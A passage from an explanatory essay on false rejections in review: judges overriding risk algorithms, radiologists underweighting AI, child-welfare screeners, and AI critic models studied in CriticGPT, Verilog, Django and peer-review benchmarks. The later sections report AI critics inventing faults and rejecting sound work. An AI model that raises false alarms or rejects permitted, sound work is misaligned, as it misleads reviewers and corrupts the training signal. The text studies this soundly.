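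The adjustment relies on an assumption about the maintainers' other kind of error. Let s be the share of a model's patches that are sound, a the share of sound patches that maintainers accept, and w the share of faulty patches that they accept. The overall acceptance rate is

A = a·s + w·(1 − s)

Dividing the acceptance rate for a model's patches by the acceptance rate for sound patches gives the share that are sound only if maintainers accept no faulty ones. Suppose half of a model's patches are sound, and maintainers accept 68% of those and 10% of the faulty ones. The overall acceptance rate is then 39%, and the adjusted score is 57% instead of the true 50%. The score could also be too low, because AI-written code has recognizable patterns, and maintainers who notice them might be stricter. The adjustment is still much better than treating every rejection as a fault in the code.

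Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Many of these rejections were probably correct. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, stresses that many of them cited functional errors, such as failing to fix the original problem, and not just style. The maintainers' reasons also varied between models in believable ways. For example, they objected to the code quality of GPT-5's patches much more than to that of Anthropic's models. But these reasons are the reviewers' opinions, and nobody separately checked whether the functional errors were real, so the study does not give a false rejection rate for AI patches.

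The tests can reject sound work too. METR counted every patch that failed them as unacceptable. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 problems, and for one problem the tests had rejected a valid patch. That is reassuring, but the patches were not a random sample. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old, so the results for AI patches are weak evidence about current models. The result for human patches does not depend on the models and is more useful here because it shows how much experienced reviewers can disagree about ordinary working code.

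### Judges who override a risk score

Some expert decisions are easier to check than code review because the outcome becomes known later. For example, judges in many American courts use an algorithm's risk estimate to help decide, soon after an arrest, whether to release the defendant until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm recommended release or detention based on the defendant's record and charges. The judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

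It is hard to say whether any single override was right, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done after release, and releasing someone who later misses a court date may still have been a reasonable decision. Angelova and her coauthors therefore compared each judge's whole record with the algorithm's at the same release rate. They held the rate fixed because a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at spotting risky defendants.

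If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the fair comparison is with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. But judges detained some of those people, so no one knows how those defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers got around this by using the fact that the court assigns cases to judges mostly by chance, so all the judges see similar people. Among low-scoring defendants, some judges release nearly everyone and others release fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate in this group against the misconduct rate of those released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the whole group, as the algorithm would have done.

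By this measure, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others, for similar defendants, and had similar years of experience. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to vivid events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other low-risk defendants.

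Differences in priorities, such as caring more about preventing violent crime than about missed court dates, do not seem to explain the judges' apparently poor predictions. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they analyzed each kind of misconduct separately, and judges in this city are legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results are therefore strong evidence that most of these judges overrode advice that was, on average, better than their own judgment, though the study cannot identify which overrides were mistakes.

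### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays to diagnose, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes without. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved their estimates when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and made them worse when the AI was uncertain.

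To find out why, the researchers fitted a formula for how people combine two sources of evidence. In simplified form, it is

log(final odds) = b · log(AI evidence) + d · log(own odds)

Here "own odds" are the radiologist's odds of disease before seeing the AI's prediction, and "AI evidence" is the factor by which the prediction should multiply them. Someone who combined the two correctly would have b = d = 1. The radiologists' b was smaller than their d, so they gave the AI too little weight.

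In an invented example, a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, so the odds are 1 to 4. The AI's prediction should multiply the odds by 6, which raises the chance to 60%. If the radiologist gives the prediction only half the weight it deserves (b = ½), the odds are multiplied by √6, or about 2.4, and the chance rises to only 38%. A radiologist who acts on anything above 50% would then dismiss a warning they should have followed.

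Underweighting cannot explain everything, though. Agarwal and colleagues show that someone whose only mistake was underweighting the AI would still benefit from its help, just less than they should. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, when both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow, and the AI's prediction is based mostly on that shadow. If the radiologist treats the prediction as new evidence, they count the shadow twice. A radiologist can therefore trust an AI too little in general and still be misled by it in particular cases.

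Agarwal and colleagues compared each diagnosis with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since many lung conditions have no definitive test. If the AI correctly detected something the panel missed, a radiologist who agreed with the AI would have been marked wrong. The results held up under several other ways of setting the standard, but all of them relied on experts' opinions rather than later outcomes.

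*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported in the first year, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected half of its reports, while others accepted nearly all of them.

Rejections may have fallen because the radiologists learned that the AI was usually right, or because they stopped checking. The researchers did not know which patients really had clots, so they could not tell which explanation was correct or how many of the AI's reports should have been rejected. In earlier studies, similar AI systems caught 88% of clots and wrongly reported clots in 14% of scans without them. If 15% of scans show a clot, nearly half of the clots such a system reports would be false,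 and rejecting 12% would be far too few.

### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

The best field evidence in favour of overrides comes from a computer error at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for risk. Some of the tool's inputs were wrong at first, often because a database query returned zero instead of the correct value. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct inputs and checked what the staff had done when the score on their screen was wrong.

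The tool marked the riskiest reports for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's permission to overrule it. They investigated 66% of the reports it marked, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the underscored reports they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

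The screeners still followed the tool in most of the cases it had wrongly marked as mandatory. Outside the highest range of scores, they also showed no comparable sign of noticing when a score was too high. The study compared the tool's scores with those from the same model with its inputs repaired, so it shows that people caught a technical fault but does not test whether they could recognize when a properly working model was wrong. They had good means of catching this fault because they had taken the call themselves, could look up the correct records, and had done the job for years without the tool.

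This does not contradict the results for the judges. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people override bad scores at a higher rate than good ones, while Angelova and colleagues asked whether the overrides as a whole improved decisions. Someone could override bad scores at a higher rate and still not improve decisions overall, by rejecting a few bad recommendations and many more good ones.

### Counting good and bad advice separately

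To measure both errors at once, researchers need to know whether each piece of advice was correct and, ideally, what the person thought before seeing it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. These people included dermatologists judging skin lesions, doctors looking for growths during colonoscopies, and members of the public trying to spot fake videos or predict which offenders would be rearrested. Only five of the underlying studies had the same people judge the same cases with and without the AI's advice. The figures for all ten datasets are estimates from a statistical model, not direct counts of people changing their minds.

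People who disagreed with an AI usually kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. They switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong, so the 80% figure doesn't necessarily reflect good judgment.

Rounded averages across the datasets allow a rough estimate of what happens in 1,000 decisions, assuming that people who already agree with the AI do not change their minds:

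| | Agreed with the AI from the start | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct (770) | 560 | 71 | 139 |
| AI wrong (230) | 100 | 26 | 104 |

Of the 243 times that people kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, they were wrong to do so 139 times, or 57%. On the measures used for reviewers' verdicts, their d′ on these disagreements was about 0.43, meaning they could barely tell good advice from bad, and their c was about −0.63, meaning they tended to reject advice.

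If we also count the cases in which people agreed with the AI from the start, they rejected 18% of all correct advice and accepted 55% of all wrong advice. The two errors were about equally common in absolute terms, with 139 false rejections and 126 wrong approvals. Most of the wrong approvals happened because the person and the AI had independently made the same mistake. The same people will therefore seem stubborn in a study limited to disagreements and gullible in one limited to the AI's mistakes.

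The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In one dataset, people had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51% of the time on their own, hardly better than guessing, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done much better by accepting more of its advice, even if they got no better at telling when it was wrong.

False rejections are sometimes less common than this. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) answered quiz questions with the help of AI and missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct answer. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. But teams were apparently much less willing to give up a wrong answer when one AI agreed with it. In those cases, they failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

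### Why people hold on to their own answer

Berger and colleagues also looked at cases where a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, broke the tie. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received its advice directly. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received its advice directly. Giving an answer first seems to make people defend it, whether or not it is correct. Some of the difference probably arises simply because a person who misread a case once is likely to misread it again.

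Expertise may make people more likely to reject sound advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis. However, Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between people who did well on a task and people who did badly in how readily they took advice or how well they told good advice from bad. Both findings could be true, because experience and accuracy are different things.

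When an AI's separate assessments agree, its advice can also become more persuasive without being more reliable. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that assessed each car's photographs and technical details separately. Some participants saw both assessments as well as the overall one. They followed the AI more often when the two assessments agreed, although it was right 75% of the time in either case. This would reduce false rejections, but only by making people accept more advice, both right and wrong.

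People sometimes override advice because of how a mistake would affect them personally. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that the recommendations changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can perhaps share the blame if things go wrong. Elections seem to matter in a similar way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate. Misconduct hardly changed. These judges had probably learned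 nothing new about the algorithm's accuracy, so a change in override rates need not mean that people's opinion of the advice has changed.

### Losing trust after seeing a mistake

People may also reject an algorithm because they have seen it fail. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes the best-known experiments on this. In the first, participants used information from business-school applications to predict how well each student did. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes more accurately. Before a final round, participants chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

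About two thirds of people who had not seen the model's earlier predictions chose the model, compared with only about a quarter of those who had seen them next to the true results. Seeing that the model predicted better than they did should have made it more attractive, but they also saw it make mistakes. Even among people who had seen both sets of predictions, most chose their own.

Later research does not support the general dislike of algorithms that the name "algorithm aversion" suggests. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* that members of the public gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. This fits the original experiment, in which most people were happy to use the model until they saw it perform. National security professionals in the 2019 research gave the algorithm's advice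 less weight than the public did, which reduced their accuracy.

Prahl and Van Swol tested the narrower claim in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2017). They did not find that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. But after one piece of bad advice, people reduced their use of automated advice more than their use of human advice. This gives some independent support for a loss of trust after an error, but not for a general aversion to algorithms.

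It is less clear how much distrust of AI explains the overrides in courts and hospitals. The clot detector surely made mistakes in its first year, yet the radiologists rejected fewer of its reports after that year. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, though only 16% of those who answered a final survey considered it inaccurate. Distrust of AI cannot explain why the maintainers rejected human-written patches, unless they thought AI had written them.

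Loss of trust may matter more for someone who reviews a single model all day, because they see every mistake it makes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that people rely on an algorithm less after seeing it repeat a mistake. This can be sensible if the mistake is likely to recur in the case at hand, but it leads to false rejections when the reviewer becomes suspicious of everything else the model does.

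### Finding more faults when there are fewer

A reviewer's idea of a fault may also change as faults become rare. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some participants, half the dots were from the blue end of the range throughout. For others, that share gradually fell to 6%, and they started to call dots blue that they would have called purple at the beginning. This happened even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become less common, and even when they offered money for being consistent.

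The effect also appeared with faces. When threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral faces as threatening. In another experiment, participants played members of an ethics committee and decided whether to approve proposed scientific studies. As clearly unethical proposals became less common, participants rejected ambiguous ones they would have approved earlier.

In signal detection terms, the criterion moves to the left. For the hypothetical reviewer who rejects 80% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones, a shift of half a standard deviation would raise these figures to about 91% and 22%. The reviewer would catch slightly more of the remaining faults but reject more than twice as much sound work, while better models make each objection less likely to be right.

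However, rarity can also make people miss what they are looking for. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who behaved like this would approve a larger share of the faulty work as models improved and faults became rarer.

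Feedback seems to have a large effect on whether people become more or less willing to report rare targets. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues compared people who were told after each answer whether it was right with people who were not. Those who got feedback became less willing to report rare targets, while the others became more willing, as in the original experiment with dots.

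Nobody appears to have tested either effect on people reviewing AI output, so we can only infer that they apply there. The inference seems most plausible for annotators who grade chatbot answers, since they often have no answer key and rarely find out whether they were right. A programmer who runs the code soon learns whether an objection was justified and may shift in the opposite direction. Of these experiments, the one using ethics proposals is closest to reviewing AI answers, but it also shows that a stricter verdict is not always a mistake, because an ambiguous proposal has no correct verdict. An organization may also deliberately expect more of a better model. To show that reviewers were making more false rejections, an experiment would have to vary how often faults occur and include answers already known to be sound.

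## AI critics that report faults that are not there

Reviewers who struggle to find faults can get help from an AI critic. Typically, the critic receives a question and a model's answer and lists suspected faults, each with the passage it concerns. A person reads the list, decides which points are right and gives a verdict. Some software teams skip the human review and accept or reject code changes based on the critic's verdict.

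Where a person does decide, a simple formula shows how much harm the critic's false alarms can do. Suppose that a reviewer working alone rejects a share f of sound answers, that the critic raises a serious false alarm about a share a of them, and that the reviewer believes a share b of those alarms. With the critic's help, the reviewer then rejects

F = ab + (1 − ab) f

of the sound answers. Take a reviewer who rejects 10% of sound answers alone, and a critic that raises false alarms about 30% of them. The reviewer will reject about 13% if they believe one alarm in ten, and 23.5% if they believe half. The formula assumes that the reviewer ignores the critic when it finds nothing. In practice a clean report might reassure them and prevent some false rejections. Researchers have measured a for several kinds of work, but they know much less about b.

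### CriticGPT

The best-known early critic is OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looks for bugs in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained. OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the critic on their ratings.

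Raters scored whether a critique contained at least one "fake problem" on a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes), and answered a separate question about nitpicks. They agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about whether it contained an invented one, so the measure of false alarms is fairly noisy. One published example shows why. CriticGPT made two specific complaints about a short encryption program, one about the name under which the program loads a library and the other about a security tag it discards. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the critic's comments is invented but don't say which, and a programmer who had never used the library would have trouble working it out.

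The researchers compared CriticGPT's critiques with critiques that contractors wrote either from scratch or by editing a CriticGPT draft. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT alone missed fewer serious problems than people alone, but it reported far more problems that did not exist. People who edited its drafts wrote critiques about as complete as CriticGPT's own, and they reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT alone but more than people alone.

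Other contractors preferred the edited critiques to those of unaided people about 60% of the time, which OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* presents as evidence that the critic adds to people's skills. But they preferred the critic's unedited critiques to those of unaided people slightly more often, 63% of the time, so removing false alarms evidently did little to make a critique more popular.

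All the code in this comparison contained a known bug, so rejecting it was right even when the critic also invented a problem. The comparison therefore measures false alarms, not false rejections. An invented problem could still cause a false correction if it led someone to rewrite a working line.

The study also shows why it is hard to find more faults without raising more false alarms. A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug and also more likely to include an invented one. If each comment has a 10% chance of being invented, a critique with two comments has a 19% chance of containing at least one invention, and a critique with five comments has a 41% chance. OpenAI could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. A program generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

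predicted rating + m × number of comments

where a separate model predicts how highly people would rate the critique, and m is a bonus for length. A larger m produces longer critiques that catch more bugs and contain more spurious claims. The people who edited the critic's drafts did better than the critic could at any setting, with fewer spurious claims for the same completeness. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance would produce the best training data.

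### Reviewers of hardware code

Since CriticGPT came out more than two years ago, newer studies have measured how often critics reject work that has no bug. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of short modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. One module in each pair passed its tests in a simulator and the other failed. A model received the specification and one of the two modules, and had to judge without running it whether the module was correct.

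Altogether, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. Each count is out of 1,368 verdicts, so they rejected 24% of the correct modules and accepted 4% of the faulty ones. The averages conceal very large differences, as four of the models show. The values of d′ and c follow from Mahmud's error rates:

| Reviewer | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected | d′ | c |
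|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 1.9 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.9 | −0.2 |

GPT-4.1 missed fewer bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5 because it objected to more than three quarters of the modules it reviewed. Its low d′ shows that it was much worse at telling faulty modules from sound ones. Half of the modules in this test were faulty, which makes a reviewer that objects readily look more accurate than it would if faults were rarer. If only 10% were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, about 73% of GPT-5.4's objections would be wrong, compared with 14% of Claude Haiku 5.5's.

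Mahmud read the rejections of correct modules and found that the models often misapplied Verilog's rules, rejected legal constructs as improper, or invented requirements. For example, a model might object to how a circuit resets when the specification has no requirement for resets. An engineer could easily believe such an objection, because many real projects have such rules.

Asking the same model again is a poor way to check a reported fault. Mahmud drew five answers from each of three models, and all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, so the models mostly repeated their mistakes. Some of the weaker models did better when they wrote out their reasons before giving a verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when it was told to trace the circuit step by step first, mainly because it rejected fewer correct modules. The same instruction did not help when the verdict still came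 first. In 15 answers from the original test, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation.

A critic can also reject a faulty module for the wrong reason. A panel of language models judged that 94% of 1,309 correct detections identified the real defect, and a person then checked the cases where the panel found a false claim. In one of the exceptions, a module had a faulty reset, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both objected to a legal construct and never mentioned the reset. An engineer who followed their advice would have changed a sound line and left the bug in place.

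### When the label is open to dispute

In six of Mahmud's initial 120 pairs, the module labelled buggy turned out to work the same way as the correct one, and had failed its tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six pairs accounted for half of the models' apparent misses, but the models had been right not to report a bug in them.

Labels can also make sound objections look like false rejections. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites. AI agents had written the patches, and all of them passed the ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model reviewed every patch at three levels of effort, so the 35 correct patches received 315 reviews in total.

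The models rejected the correct patches in 27 of these reviews, or 9%. In 18 of the 27, the reviewer named a real defect that the project's official fix also has. Another 5 named a real defect outside the issue that the patch was meant to solve, and 1 named a real defect within it. Only 1 described a defect that did not exist, and the claims in the remaining 2 were impossible to verify.

A patch counted as correct if it solved the problem as well as the official fix did. By this standard, a reviewer can be wrong to reject a patch for a real defect if the official fix has the same defect. The disagreement is about whether the defect justifies rejecting the patch, and a developer might reasonably want to know about it either way.

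The breakdown of the 27 rejections may be unreliable because language models, including two that had also served as reviewers, did the classification and no person checked it. Several rejections may also concern the same patch. More importantly, Shen and colleagues revised 11 of the 90 labels after the reviews. By the original labels, the models rejected correct patches in 37 of 270 reviews, or 14%. The researchers acknowledge that revising labels after seeing the verdicts can favour the reviewer, though they checked every patch and set their rules before rescoring.

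These models made the opposite error from most of the models in Mahmud's test. Depending on the model and effort, they accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected only 6% to 20% of the correct ones. They accepted so many wrong patches partly because those patches had already passed one set of tests, so their faults were hard to find. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked.

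The instructions and tools differed too. Shen and colleagues told the models to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and gave them the tools to run code. Mahmud's models could not run code, and they were warned not to assume that valid code works correctly. How often AI critics object therefore depends on the model, the task and the instructions, and they do not always reject too much.

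A critic's comments can also be more useful than its verdict. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model had described the defect in its comments. A person who read those comments could have caught the defect.

### False alarms about scientific papers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI systems that review scientific papers. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also gave the systems the unaltered papers. They counted how many of the problems the systems reported in the unaltered papers were clearly false.

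Most false alarm rates were low. Apart from two small models that performed badly throughout, every system had a rate below 9% on the astrophysics papers. On the machine-learning papers, six of the nine other systems had rates below 10%, and the remaining three had rates between 11.5% and 22.7%. Reports of mathematical errors were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these reports were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of reports about general issues such as inconsistencies in the text.

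These rates are shares of the problems reported, so they cannot be compared with the rates for hardware code, which are shares of the sound work rejected. Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, made only 3 false reports among 106 in astrophysics (2.8%), but as many as 3 of the 15 papers (20%) may have received one. The rate can also rise when the number of false reports falls. When GPT-5.5 received longer instructions, its false reports on machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its rate rose from 9% to 13% because it also made far fewer other reports.

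Finding more errors does not always mean raising more false alarms. The same longer instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate for planted errors in astrophysics from 37% to 53%, and its false alarm rate from 1.0% to 5.2%. But when the model worked inside Claude Code, where it could run calculations, the instructions raised its detection rate from 29% to 61% and lowered its false alarm rate. They led it to write and run programs that checked the papers' numbers, which it had not done without them. This looks like an improvement in sensitivity and not just a shift of criterion.

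The real number of false alarms may be higher, since the count excludes ambiguous reports. Language models judged most of the reports, and Skepthical's own mathematics checker judged the mathematical ones. The researchers' human check covered only the detection of planted errors in a single paper.

### Do people filter out the false alarms?

The contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts often deleted its comments, but some of its false alarms still got through.

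Evidence from everyday software development is more plentiful but harder to interpret. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used AI code reviewer, and developers' replies to them. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%, and the other 7.3% started a team discussion.

According to the developers, only 43% of the comments they rejected, or about 24% of all the comments in the study, reported a fault that did not exist. Another 42% of the rejected comments were valid but conflicted with what the developer wanted. In one case, CodeRabbit recommended handling errors in a new function, and the developer replied that the code was only a prototype. A further 10% were outside the scope of the change, and 5% concerned something the developers had already dealt with. Like METR's maintainers, these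 developers often had reasons for rejection that were unrelated to whether the code worked.

Even this figure relies on the developers' word. In one example, CodeRabbit warned that a program might load pages forever, and the developer answered that the server decides whether another page exists. The developer was probably right, but Lin and colleagues did not test this, and a warning about a real bug would be counted as a false alarm if the developer wrongly dismissed it. These developers were often defending their own code, and people tend to keep their own answers when an AI disagrees.

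The data don't identify the opposite mistake, where a developer believes a false alarm and "fixes" working code, because that comment counts as accepted. So the study can show that developers dismiss many comments, but not what share of false alarms they believe, which is the b in the formula.

The overall rejection rate may also be too high. GPT-5.1 sorted most of the replies, under instructions to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed with the comment or brought in a colleague. Even asking CodeRabbit a question would count as rejecting its comment. The study also left out the comments that got no reply, about 91% of the total.

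Other studies get very different acceptance rates because they count different things. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its discussion as resolved on GitHub. By this measure, developers resolved 72.9% of the comments from Copilot, 67.2% from Cursor and 54.8% from Codex. Developers can mark a discussion as resolved without changing any code, so these figures may overstate how many comments they agreed with.

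*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a much stricter measure. It looked only at comments that proposed specific replacement code, and counted a proposal as adopted if the project's final code had moved closer to it. Projects adopted 16.6% of the AI proposals and 56.5% of the human ones. But a proposal could count as not adopted even if the developer agreed that there was a bug and fixed it another way.

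Developers may have accepted some comments that count as rejected under one of these measures. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment but never marked it as resolved. In another 112, the developer had written the code that way on purpose. Only 67 (14%) involved a suggestion the developer considered incorrect.

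Zhong and colleagues found that 85% to 87% of the review conversations started by an AI ended after its first comment. This silence is also hard to interpret, because some developers make the suggested change without replying, while others may not read the comment at all. Developers who ignore an AI critic avoid harm from its false alarms, but they also lose the benefit of its correct reports.

### Can a wrong critique change a correct verdict?

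To measure b directly, researchers would have to show people answers known to be sound, attach a report of an invented fault to some of the answers, and compare the verdicts. None of these studies did this, but two smaller experiments by McAleese and colleagues came close.

In one experiment, OpenAI researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed a "flawless" answer without a critique, they gave it a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

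McAleese and colleagues treat this as evidence that the critic found hundreds of real errors. Many of them probably were real, since the critic had picked out answers that seemed faulty, and people do miss errors. But the evidence for these errors is that people agreed with the critique after reading it. If some of those people believed an invented fault, their verdicts were false rejections, and the experiment would have counted them as successes. The contractors clearly did not accept everything, because in the other 76% of cases the critique did not lead them to lower the rating substantially.

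The other experiment used tests as an independent standard of correctness. Contractors compared pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Critiques of both solutions made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly.

This is mildly reassuring, because critiques that systematically turned people against correct solutions would have lowered their accuracy. But the contractors had to choose one solution from each pair, so if the critiques made them more suspicious of both, their choices might not change. The same suspicion might lead a reviewer who judges one answer at a time to reject more sound work. The experiment can detect a change in how well people tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it would largely miss it if they became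 more suspicious of all solutions.

Data that Berger and colleagues collected on AI advice give a rough estimate of b. When people disagreed with an AI that was wrong, they switched to its answer about 20% of the time. A critique might be more persuasive than a bare answer because it gives a reason, or less persuasive because a specific claim is easier to check. If b is 20%, a reviewer who rejects 10% of sound work when working alone would reject about 15% with a critic that raises false alarms as often as GPT-5.4 did on the hardware modules. With a critic that raises them as rarely as Claude Haiku 5.5 did, the reviewer would still reject close to 10%.

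## How wrong verdicts change the training signal

A reviewer who corrects an explanation marks the word or image patch that the model should ignore, but a verdict of "accept" or "reject" covers the whole answer. Training a model on such verdicts strengthens or weakens any behaviour that tends to occur with them. A false rejection can therefore weaken sound behaviour that the reviewer had no opinion about.

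### From a verdict to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned high rewards. The simplest way to turn verdicts into rewards is to count an accepted answer as 1 and a rejected one as 0. In mathematics and programming, a program usually gives the verdict by comparing the answer with a key or running tests. When people give the verdicts, developers usually train a reward model to predict them, because training uses far more answers than people could read.

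One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. If answer i earns the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and two of the answers are sound. With correct verdicts, each sound answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each faulty one −0.58. If the reviewer wrongly rejects one of the sound answers, its advantage drops to −0.38, the same as for the six faulty answers. If the reviewer rejects both, all eight rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

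Over many answers, the average rewards of sound and faulty work decide what the model learns. Let a be the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer accepts and b the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. A sound answer earns 1 unless the reviewer rejects it, so its average reward is 1 − b. A faulty answer earns 1 only if the reviewer accepts it, so its average is a. If "truth" is 1 for a sound answer and 0 for a faulty one, a single formula covers both:

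E[reward | truth] = a + (1 − a − b) × truth

If a reviewer accepts 20% of faulty outputs (a = 0.2) and rejects 10% of sound ones (b = 0.1), faulty outputs receive an average reward of 0.2 and sound ones 0.9. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 under perfect verdicts. Both averages include the same amount, a, which has no effect on training because it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Statisticians call the remaining difference, 1 − a − b, Youden's index, or J. In signal detection theory it is written H − F, the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects minus the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects.

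### Errors that strike at random

The formula describes training well if errors are random, meaning that every sound answer runs the same risk of rejection and every faulty answer has the same chance of acceptance. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does in that case. If J is positive, sound answers gradually displace faulty ones, more slowly when J is smaller. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving. If J is negative, training favours faulty answers.

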